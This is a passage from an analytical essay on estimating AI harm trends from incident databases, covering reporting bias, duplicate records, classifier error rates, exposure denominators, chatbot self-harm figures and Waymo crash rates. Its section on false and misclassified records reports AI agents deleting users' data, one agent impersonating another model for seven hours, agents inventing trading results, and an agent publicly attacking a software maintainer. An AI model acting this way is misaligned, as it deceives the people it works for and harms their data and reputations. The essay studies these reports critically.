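Comparing severe and mild cases can help distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in reporting. People usually report severe harms even without publicity, so publicity can increase the reporting of mild ones by a larger factor. Suppose there are 50 severe incidents with a reporting probability of 80% and 5,000 mild ones with a probability of 1%, which give 40 severe and 50 mild records. If both kinds of incident double, the records become 80 and 100. If the incidents stay the same but the probabilities rise to 90% and 2%, the records become 45 and 100. Mild records double in both cases, so only the severe records show whether harm has increased.

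The test is weaker when there are few severe records. With 40, a swing of a dozen could easily be due to chance. The test can also mislead when a change causes only mild harm, because the number of severe cases would stay flat and wrongly suggest that only reporting had changed.

The test works less well for chatbots than for car crashes. A death leaves an official record, but the record may not mention a chatbot, and relatives may not think to look for one until they read about a similar case. Publicity can therefore increase the reporting of deaths as much as that of milder harms. In a car crash, a deployed air bag is hard to overlook, and the company often knows which system was driving.

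### Correcting recent months for delay

Late entries are easier to correct for, provided each record has both the incident date and the entry date. Analysts arrange the counts in a reporting triangle, with a row for each period and a column for each length of delay. The figures below are invented and show the triangle as of the end of the fourth quarter.

| Quarter of incident | Recorded by end of quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Estimated final count |
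|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Q2 | 50 | 75 | 90 | – | 90 |
| Q3 | 60 | 90 | – | – | 108 |
| Q4 | 48 | – | – | – | 86 |

In the rows with enough history, the count grows by half in the first quarter of delay, by a fifth in the next, and not at all after that. Applying the same growth to the newer rows gives 90 × 1.2 = 108 for the third quarter and 48 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 86 for the fourth. This correction reduces the fall between those quarters from 47% to 20%.

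The AI Incident Database could support such a table, since Richards and colleagues note that its download includes submission details for each report. But the method assumes that delays follow the same pattern as before. If a scandal makes volunteers submit articles faster, the newest row is already more complete than usual, and the correction will be too large. If editors fall behind, it will be too small. The method also cannot correct for incidents that never become records.

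### Estimating the unseen total from two databases

Capture-recapture is a way of estimating those missing incidents. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists apply it to overlapping disease registers. Suppose database A holds 300 incidents and database B holds 200, and 60 appear in both. A therefore contains 30% of B's incidents. If A is no more likely to hold an incident that B holds than any other, then A contains about 30% of all incidents, and the total is about 1,000. In general,

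N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two databases and m is the overlap. The two databases together hold 440 different incidents, which would leave 560 unseen.

The estimate depends on the databases being independent, and they aren't if they share news sources. Suppose there are 4,000 incidents, but only 1,000 ever reach the news. A records 30% of those 1,000 and B records 20%, each without regard to the other. The counts are again 300 and 200, with an overlap of 60, so the formula again gives 1,000. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the other 3,000. If databases of the same size had drawn independently on all 4,000, they would have shared only about 15.

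The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share much of their news coverage, so an estimate based on the two would very likely be too low. Famous cases, which both databases are almost sure to catch, would lower it further. Missed matches would raise it. If the analyst failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Such errors are a real risk when the databases define incidents differently and one of them splits events into several entries.

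A better pair would be a news database (A) and a source that doesn't depend on the press (B), such as hospital records or complaints to a regulator. The analyst could do the calculation before and after a change to the AI system. If A held 30% of B's incidents before the change and 45% afterwards, A's coverage has probably improved, and some of the growth in its count comes from that improvement. With two news databases, the same comparison would measure only how well A covers incidents reported in the news.

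### Do stable biases cancel?

Many analysts accept that incident counts are incomplete but compare trends anyway. Mengesha and colleagues justify this by arguing that stable sources of bias cancel out across periods, as long as the measurement method stays fixed. This argument needs four premises.

1. In each period, the number of records is the number of true incidents multiplied by the reporting probability, with few false records or a constant share of them.
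2. For each kind of harm, the reporting probability is the same in both periods.
3. The mix of kinds of harm is the same in both periods.
4. The analyst counts both periods in the same way, with the same definitions and the same allowance for late entries.

The ratio of recorded incidents therefore equals the ratio of true incidents. The argument is valid, but it applies only if its premises hold, and the changes at NHTSA and the AI Incident Database show how easily the second and fourth can fail.

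A change in the mix of incidents can raise the number of records even if the total number of incidents stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 dramatic incidents, of which 10% are recorded, and 1,000 undramatic ones, of which 1% are, for a total of 110 records. If the next year has 1,500 dramatic incidents and 500 undramatic ones, recorded at the same rates, the number of records rises 41% to 155. Comparing one kind of harm at a time avoids mistaking this change for a rise in total incidents.

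A narrower question doesn't help when the event under study itself draws attention. Suppose an update increases harm, and news coverage of the first victims leads others to come forward. If the probability that an incident is reported rises in proportion to the number of incidents, the records will show the right direction of change but greatly exaggerate its size. Twice as many incidents will produce four times as many records, and a tripling of the records will mean only 73% more incidents.

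An analyst who knew how strongly attention responds to harm could work back from the records to the harm rate if attention responded to nothing else, but it also responds to other things, including the update itself. A heavily advertised release leads journalists and users to look for faults. If the harm rate stays the same while the reporting probability goes from 2% to 3%, the records rise by half, starting on the day of the release. The analyst would then infer an increase in harm that did not happen, and the timing would seem to confirm that the update caused it.

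Mengesha and colleagues claim that biases cancel out if they are stable, not that the biases in AI records are stable. In their study of self-harm, they based the trend on usage data and company figures, and used the databases only to set a minimum. Stability is most plausible for records that hardly depend on anyone's decision to report, such as air bag deployments that cars transmit automatically and are counted under one version of the rules. It is least plausible for news stories about a chatbot in the weeks after a well-publicised update.

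## False, duplicated and misclassified records

In the invented case, the share of false records rose from 10% before the update to 17% after it, which inflated the growth in the count. An analyst working with an actual incident database does not know these shares and has to work out which records are false.

### Several entries for one event

Duplicates are hard to remove. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and links that showed AI systems scheming or doing something related, such as ignoring an order to stop. They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Of the 895 posts they accepted from October 2025 to March 2026, 112 were about a single event, in which an AI agent deleted a user's emails.

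Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged such duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording, then combining groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days of each other. This rule combined reports from six unrelated users who had each lost data to Anthropic's Claude, so a further review split them into six incidents. The review also split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents, though two would have been more accurate. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the posts were later reports of deletions already in the group, and another was a round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents. The error is small relative to the final total of 698 incidents, but the review did not cover groups of fewer than three posts. The paper's list of software also gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for what they call manual review.

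The number of duplicates can depend on publicity. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about one incident may keep appearing for months or years, long after the OECD monitor's four-day window. An incident that leads to a long lawsuit can therefore produce many entries, while an incident the press covers only briefly produces a single entry.

Some harms have no obvious unit for editors to count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* uses the scandal to illustrate the choice between filing a single event and filing one for each family. Editors can use either rule to compare two years if they apply the same rule to both.

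### One entry for many cases

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots and self-harm, using a language model that estimated how many cases each entry covered. The model found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

Six of the 12 entries for 2025 were about individuals, three described safety tests in which no user was at risk, and three summarised a wider pattern. Two of these summaries accounted for almost all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. Neither is a count of conversations that went wrong, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may have received a good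 answer, and the assessment covered products rather than events.

Mengesha and colleagues explain where the jump came from, but they treat database totals as a hard lower bound on harm, on the grounds that true harm cannot be less than recorded harm. This is reasonable for AI harm as a whole, most of which nobody records. It can fail for a narrow category if entries that don't belong there make up most of a small total. This did not matter here, because their separate estimate from usage data was in the millions.

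The OECD monitor has the same problem, and in one case it recorded news of an incident count as a new incident. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (August 2026) reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of Shaffer Shane's organisation, had logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total. The cases came from users' posts on X. The OECD monitor filed this news as *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. According to the entry's machine-written explanation, the article described direct and significant harms rather than just responses or potential risks.

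The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) shows that the monitor had done the same in March with the earlier study of 698 incidents. Its software classified 14 of the 15 articles about the study as describing an incident. It classified the other as describing a hazard because that article mentioned no direct harm. The monitor thus gained two incidents from two totals published by one research group. An analyst who cited the monitor as independent confirmation of the observatory's trend would be counting the same posts twice.

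### Real events in the wrong category

A user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on one of the user's drives, including years of photographs. It is correct to count this incident as a data loss, but it may be wrong to count it as scheming, since Antigravity seems to have misunderstood the instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain several of their more severe cases better than scheming does.

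Definitions also matter when counting incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public list of AI incidents and controversies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined six entries and judged that three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. These concerned Adobe's use of competitors' images for training, OpenAI's use of YouTube videos for training, and journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. All three belong in a list of controversies, but an analyst who treated the whole list as a count of harms would overstate the harm, though six entries are too few to estimate by how much.

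### Staged transcripts, wrong names and confessions

Anyone can edit a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reproduce one, which they say they cannot verify, that appears to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarises Claude's reasoning for the user. They consider links to shared conversations more reliable because users cannot edit them. But a genuine link can still mislead if the user provoked the behaviour with earlier instructions that the link doesn't show. They instruct their classifier to reject jokes, promotions and deliberately provoked behaviour, but this helps only when the staging is visible.

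A record can also blame the wrong model for a real event. In one reported case, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A complaint during those hours would probably have named Anthropic's model. This kind of error is especially damaging to attempts to attribute harm to a training change, because it adds an incident to one model's count and removes it from another's.

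The Kimi agent eventually confessed, and so did several others. One agent wrote that it had recommended a design because of a "control bias" that would keep it at the centre of the system, and another that it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". Investigators can often check the factual part of such a confession, for example by searching the logs for the tests that supposedly produced the results. The confession is much weaker evidence of motive, because a language model responds to an accusation by generating a plausible reply, and if it tends to agree with users, it may accept a motive that the user suggested. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise similar caution about reasoning traces. Without the confessed motive, many of these records would describe ordinary mistakes.

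### Small error rates and large piles of posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, passed 183,420 of them to Claude Opus 4.6, which scored them from 0 to 9 and accepted the 895 that scored at least 5. If Opus had wrongly accepted just 0.3% of the irrelevant posts, about 550 of the accepted records, or more than 60%, would be false. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false records when nearly all the posts are irrelevant.

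Of the 698 incidents left after merging duplicates, 516 scored exactly 5, which the scoring rules allow when the evidence is partial or its credibility is in some doubt. A slightly stricter threshold would have removed about three quarters of them.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine language models with the experts' consensus. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. The experts scored 0.70 with each other, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 with their consensus. The 0.77 may slightly overstate the model's agreement with the experts, because the researchers chose the model for its performance on the same 52 posts.

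The test shows that the model ranks posts much as experts do, but it cannot show how often the model accepts irrelevant ones. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, not at random, and even 52 random posts would be far too few. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the model would have an 86% chance of making no errors on 52 irrelevant posts. If it made none, the true rate could still be as high as 5.6%, with 95% confidence. The total of 895 acceptances already shows that the rate was below 0.5%. Showing that it was below 0.3% would require the model to classify about 1,000 randomly chosen irrelevant posts without error.

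Checking the posts the model accepted would take less work. If reviewers investigated a random 200 of the 895 and found 40 to be false, they could estimate the false share at 20%, give or take about six percentage points. Reviewers would need evidence beyond the post itself, because experts and models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading screenshot. The same caution applies to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which describes a pilot study of whether eight language models classify incidents as consistently as expert reviewers.

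More data will not average out an error that a classifier makes consistently. The LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test environment in which a detector treated an empty file as a covert violation and so scored OpenAI's o1 as scheming. The detector would presumably make the same error whenever the file was empty.

### Why steady errors can hide a rise

False positives cast doubt on the total of 698 incidents, but they cast less doubt on the reported rise from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts the model scored grew from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7. If the false-positive rate was constant, the number of false positives grew by the same factor, much less than the 4.9-fold rise in incidents.

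The rate of 0.3% is too high to have applied throughout, because it would have produced 93 false acceptances in the first month, when only 65 incidents were recorded. A constant rate could be at most about 0.2%, assuming that false posts rarely duplicate one another. At a constant 0.1%, 31 of the first month's recorded incidents and 53 of the last month's would be false. Genuine incidents would then have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266, but the false records would have diluted this to the fivefold rise in the recorded total.

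This defence fails if the rate itself rose. Companies released several more capable agents during the study, and a failed coding job may look more like scheming than a wrong answer in a chat does. If posts about agents became more common, the same model could have made more mistakes in March than in October.

The subtraction of expected errors is part of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q be the share of posts that the classifier accepts, π the share that are genuine, s the classifier's sensitivity (the share of genuine posts that it accepts), and a its false-positive rate. The accepted posts are the genuine ones it catches plus the irrelevant ones it lets through:

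q = πs + (1 − π)a

Solving for the genuine share gives

π = (q − a) / (s − a).

In the study, q was 895/183,420, or 0.488%. The table assumes a sensitivity of 80%, which nobody has measured.

| False-positive rate | Estimated genuine posts among the 183,420 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,119 |
| 0.1% | 891 |
| 0.2% | 662 |

Raising the assumed false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points reduces the estimate by 41%. If the assumed rate is higher than q, the formula gives a negative number of genuine posts, which means the assumption is wrong. The formula estimates posts rather than events, so the analyst still has to merge duplicates.

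Comparing two periods requires less information. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in both, the term s − a cancels. The analyst then needs only the false-positive rate to calculate how much the number of genuine posts grew, without knowing what share of them the classifier missed.

### Records from an unknown source

When nobody has measured the error rates, an analyst can still assume a limit on the share of false records. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which most of the data come from the process of interest, while a share ε comes from a source about which the analyst assumes nothing:

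observed distribution = (1 − ε) × genuine distribution + ε × unknown distribution.

The unknown source can be any mixture of hoaxes, duplicates and misread news stories. Huber looked for estimates that stay close to the truth whatever that source produces. A total of estimated cases does not stay close, because two summary entries out of 12 raised the total to as much as 110,025. The number of entries is much more robust, because removing those two lowers the count only from 12 to 10.

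Horowitz and Manski (1995) worked out which answers remain possible if the share of bad data is no greater than some limit λ. Suppose 72 of the invented assistant's 120 later records, or 60%, mention its memory feature, and up to 20% of the 120 have no incident behind them. If all 24 possible false records mention memory, 48 of the 96 genuine ones do, or 50%. If none of the 24 does, 72 of the 96 genuine ones do, or 75%. In general, when a share q of the records has some feature, the share among genuine records lies between

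(q − λ) / (1 − λ) and q / (1 − λ),

with limits at 0 and 1. The range is different if all 120 incidents happened but up to 24 of the records are wrong about whether memory was involved. The true share then lies between q − λ and q + λ, or 40% and 80%. An invented incident and a real one with the wrong details therefore need different calculations.

The same reasoning limits how much the number of genuine records could have grown. If up to 20% of the records in either quarter may be false, there were between 32 and 40 genuine records before the update and between 96 and 120 after it. Their number therefore grew by a factor of at least 96/40 = 2.4 and at most 120/32 = 3.75. False records alone could explain the tripling only if they made up at least two thirds of the later quarter's records.

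This range allows every false record to fall in the same quarter. An analyst who finds that too cautious might assume that the false shares in the two quarters differed by no more than five percentage points, which would narrow the range to between 2.8 and 3.2. But we know the true values in this case. The false shares were 10% and 17%, more than five points apart, and the ratio was 100/36, or 2.78, just outside the narrower range. The wider range contains the true ratio because it makes no assumption about how similar the false shares were.

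### Errors that follow the suspected cause

False records might well become more common after an update, because the attention a release attracts can bring jokes and exaggerated complaints. Users may also blame the newest model for whatever goes wrong, especially if the app does not show which version answered.

Suppose the old and new versions of a model handle equal numbers of conversations, and users attribute 40 of 100 recorded incidents to the old version and 60 to the new one. If users name the wrong version at random 20% of the time, whichever version was responsible, the old version caused about 33 incidents and the new one about 67. The errors then make the new version look 1.5 times as harmful as the old one when it is twice as harmful. But if users always identify the new version correctly and also blame it for 20% of the old version's incidents, each version caused 50, and the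 recorded difference comes entirely from the errors.

The records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. The analyst needs to find out how users make mistakes, perhaps by comparing a sample of complaints with the company's logs. Random errors don't always shrink the differences between versions. When several versions are in use, a harmless one can look harmful if users often confuse it with a harmful one.

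### How far cleaning can go

Editors can merge duplicates, set summaries aside and apply one definition throughout. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. Reviewers comparing two periods should preferably not see the date or the name of the model. Otherwise they may be more willing to believe complaints about a model that already has a bad reputation.

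Investigation can also strengthen a record. In the highest-scoring case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. Few incidents receive this much scrutiny, and those that do tend to be famous, so a database that kept only verified incidents would depend even more on publicity.

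Strict rules remove true records along with false ones. Accepting only shared chat links would exclude doctored screenshots, but it would also exclude records about many agents that work outside a chat window, because their users have only screenshots to share. Editors also can't correct a model's name if the only evidence is a user's mistaken belief about which model was running.

Cleaning the records therefore usually narrows the range of possible answers but doesn't reduce it to one. Suppose reviewers of the invented assistant's records confirm 33 of the 40 earlier ones, reject 3 and cannot decide about 4. Of the 120 later ones, they confirm 94, reject 16 and cannot decide about 10. That leaves between 33 and 37 genuine records before the update and between 94 and 104 after it, so the ratio of later to earlier records is between 2.5 and 3.2. If the reviewers could settle every doubtful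 case, they would get the true ratio of 2.78. That is still twice the factor of 1.39 by which the harm rate rose, because people also used the assistant more and reported a larger share of the incidents.

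## Measuring exposure and harm per use

Dividing a count of harms by exposure removes the growth that comes from increased use alone. But exposure has no natural unit, and the harm rate can appear to rise or fall depending on which unit the analyst picks.

### Choosing the unit

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three things a hospital could count as exposure to clinical AI. The smallest is the model inference, which is any output the software generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the software recommends something and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter during which any AI system was active. The invented figures below describe a hospital whose software produces risk scores twice as often after an update.

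| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 40 | 48 | +20% |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 60,000 | +20% |
| Model outputs | 2 million | 4 million | +100% |
| **Harms per 1,000 encounters** | 4.0 | 4.8 | +20% |
| **Harms per 1,000 decisions** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| **Harms per million outputs** | 20 | 12 | −40% |

All three rates are correct, but the update doubled the outputs and prompted more decisions, so dividing by either of them hides its effect. The number of patients who arrive doesn't depend on the software. The encounter is therefore the best of the three units for judging whether the update hurt patients. In general, an analyst should divide by something the suspected change could not have altered. The rate per decision is still useful for finding the cause. Here it suggests that the recommendations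 increased in number but got no worse.

Santoro notes that encounters are the easiest of the three to estimate from existing data, but that they count a stay in which AI played a trivial part the same as one in which it was the main basis for the diagnosis. He adds that showing the software caused the harm would require a comparison with unassisted care, however well the rate is measured.

The unit matters even more when someone is trying to do harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked at investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, including fraud that didn't involve AI. The number of American adults online hardly changed, so complaints per adult online rose by about half. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempted deepfake scams grew faster than successful ones, which would mean the harm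 per attempt fell. They declined to give a verdict because nobody counts the attempts.

For chatbots, an analyst can count users, conversations, messages, or only the conversations in which a user is at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The share of messages is a third of the share of users even though its definition is broader, presumably because people at risk also write about other things.

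The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be errors.

If a chatbot can do this kind of harm only to users at risk, then

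harm per conversation = share of conversations at risk × failure rate in those conversations.

The company's training mainly affects the failure rate, while the share at risk depends largely on who uses the product and what for.

### When the mix of users shifts

Suppose people who used a chatbot mostly for work begin to ask it for personal advice as well.

| | Conversations before (million) | Conversations after (million) | Harms per million, before | Harms per million, after |
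|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Personal advice | 2 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| **All** | **10** | **20** | **100** | **175** |

As when the assistant's maker admitted teenagers, the overall rate rises, here by 75%, although the rate for each group is flat.

Standardisation removes this effect by applying both periods' rates to the same mix of conversations. If w is the share of each group g in the chosen mix and h is that group's harm rate, then

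standardised rate = Σ w_g × h_g.

With the earlier mix, the later rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100, the same as the earlier rate. Standardisation can also show an improvement even when the overall rate rises. If an update had cut both groups' rates by a fifth, to 40 and 240, the overall rate would still have risen to 140, but the standardised rate would have fallen to 80.

The choice of mix matters when the groups' rates move in different directions. Suppose the update lowers the rate for work from 50 to 30 and raises the rate for personal advice from 300 to 360. The overall rate then falls from 100 to 96 on the earlier mix but rises from 175 to 195 on the later one. The later mix is the right one for estimating how much harm the update did to the people who used it. A company deciding whether to release the update to customers who use the chatbot only for work needs only the work rate.

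Standardisation works only for groups that the analyst can identify among both the harms and the conversations. If requests for personal advice become more desperate, the harm rate within that group will rise even if the chatbot stays the same. Santoro wants clinical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an average can hold steady while outcomes for one group get worse.

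### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to separate exposure from harm. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and what period is covered. In their main case, exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They compare 2024 with 2025.

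They estimated exposure from ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They kept the roughly 18% who live in the US, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up for other chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. Multiplying by OpenAI's 0.15% and adding up the months gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. These totals are closer to user-weeks than conversations, since a person who has five such conversations in a week counts once, and a conversation that runs over several weeks counts several times.

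To estimate harm, they multiplied each month's conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's tests of its models. They assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated the model. They estimated about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per use fell by about 44%. The framework's name for this combination is "Mitigating". "Escalating" means both exposure and harm per use are rising, "Concentrating" means exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "Receding" means both are falling.

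Mengesha and colleagues also give each verdict a weight. They assign each estimate an uncertainty factor u and assume a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Here they chose u by rough judgement, using 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A program then repeatedly draws random values for all four quantities and classifies each draw, treating a change of less than about 5% as flat.

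On these inputs, harm per use falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. Mengesha and colleagues then reduce the combined weight of the four verdicts to roughly the difference between those two shares and assign the rest to "Unclassifiable". Their published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately discounted score, lower than the model's probability of about 82% that harm per use fell.

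### What the verdict rests on

Harm per use in 2024 is 2.4 million divided by 4 million, or 60%, which is the failure rate that Mengesha and colleagues used as an input. The 33% for 2025 is the average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. The fall in harm per use therefore only reflects the results of OpenAI's tests. The minimum taken from incident records is so far below these estimates that leaving the records out would not have changed the verdict.

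Changing the assumption that 0.15% of users were at risk throughout both years would change the estimates of exposure and harm but not harm per use, because the share cancels. OpenAI measured the share only in late 2025 and says it may change materially as users' behaviour changes. If the true share in 2024 was 0.10%, exposure that year was 2.7 million and harm 1.6 million, so both grew faster than the published figures imply, but harm per use was still 60%. The cancellation assumes that the people at risk in 2025 were as easy to answer well as those in 2024.

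Errors in the number of users cancel in the same way, but the program draws harm and exposure independently, as if they came from separate measurements. In about a tenth of the draws for 2024, harmful conversations outnumber total conversations. The uncertainty about the trend actually comes from the failure rates.

OpenAI selected its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent normal traffic. An improvement on hard cases could still carry over to ordinary ones, but its size depends on the test. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but when clinicians compared replies from the updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, they found only 52% fewer undesirable ones. The clinicians agreed with each other in 71–77% of cases. Rival chatbots may not have improved when ChatGPT did. The table shows how these uncertainties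 would change the result for 2025. It assumes that use grew steadily through the year and that ChatGPT's share of use was 65% in August and September and 60% afterwards.

| Assumption about August to December 2025 | Harm per use in 2025 | Change from 60% in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As Mengesha and colleagues assumed | 33% | −44% |
| Clinicians' 52% reduction instead of the assumed rates | 43% | −29% |
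| No improvement in other chatbots | 44% | −27% |
| Clinicians' reduction, and no improvement in other chatbots | 49% | −18% |

Harm per use falls in every row, but the drop in the last row is less than half that in the first. OpenAI also estimated from recent real traffic that undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm were 65% less common than with the August version of GPT-5. This estimate supports the direction of the trend, but it is again the company's own measurement. It also cannot separate the effects of training and deployment, because OpenAI retrained the model at the same time as it redirected sensitive conversations to safer models and added other safeguards.

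Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and list most of these weaknesses. They had no test results for models older than GPT-4o, and the figures don't account for users who choose a model other than the default. They are particularly worried that ChatGPT's figures may poorly represent teenagers and platforms where users talk to invented characters. They also stress that Mitigating does not indicate the scale of harm, which they estimate grew by more than a million conversations.

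They also caution that comparing two annual totals can hide a rise and fall within a year. Their inputs imply that harmful conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to 29,000 in December 2025. Harm per use did not improve until August 2025. An analyst interested in the effect of GPT-5 would learn more from the monthly figures than from the verdict.

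The framework lets an analyst decline to classify a harm, for example when experts can only give a range spanning more than two orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues did this for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Fewer than ten cases are documented a year, while US federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over several years. They consider "Unclassifiable" a valid finding because it shows where data are missing and so where a government should require disclosure. It also keeps readers from taking a lack of records as evidence of safety.

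### Driverless cars

Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a road safety institute that US insurers fund. Santoro is therefore too optimistic in arguing that driverless cars are the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist, on the grounds that regulators can divide crashes by miles.

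Mengesha and colleagues ran into this gap when they estimated a crash rate for all US driverless vehicles. Federal records gave them 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They had to estimate 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's total, averaging the results for market shares of 49% and 68%. The estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and Mitigating got a weight of 91%. Using only one of the market shares would have given a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. Some of the fall may also be due to a change in the reporting rules in June 2025.

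Waymo's mileage allows a much better comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into 11 types. According to Human Progress, the results include 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists.

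IIHS independently analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024. Collision Repair Mag gives its counts as 64 Waymo crashes of the kind people report to the police in almost 50 million driverless miles, and 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. A 95% interval for the reduction, allowing only for chance variation in the 64 Waymo crashes, is about 60% to 76%.

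Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very unreliable because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and at the average human rate that distance would result in about two crashes.

Human crash rates also vary by place. For crashes with serious injuries, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A robotaxi company that moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco should expect its overall rate to rise even if its software stayed the same. The headline figure of 68% matches the simple ratio of the pooled rates, which suggests IIHS did not adjust it for the different mix of cities on each side.

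### Making the crash counts comparable

Robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that human drivers would never report. IIHS says that around half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. An analyst can correct for this difference by raising the human count or lowering the robotaxi count.

Waymo's earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, raised the count of human drivers' crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) says that the comparison corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type, and found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries. If a third of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, correcting for underreporting multiplies the human rate by 1.5. Without that correction, an 80% reduction would become 70%.

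IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes on public roads and counted only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This probably favours human drivers, because many of them fail to report crashes that they should. But the count also depends on the researchers' judgement and on what the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to a comparable set and got 27%, counting doubtful cases. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, its crash rate would still be 61% below the human rate.

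Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. Insurance claims avoid that problem, though they can miss minor damage that people settle privately. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars.

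Another objection, made in a Streetsblog USA headline, is that the human safety bar is far too low. The human figures do include drunk and drowsy drivers, so a company can beat the average driver and still cause crashes that a sober, attentive driver would avoid. This doesn't make the comparison wrong. The IIHS result also covers only Waymo, in parts of four cities, and excludes freeways.

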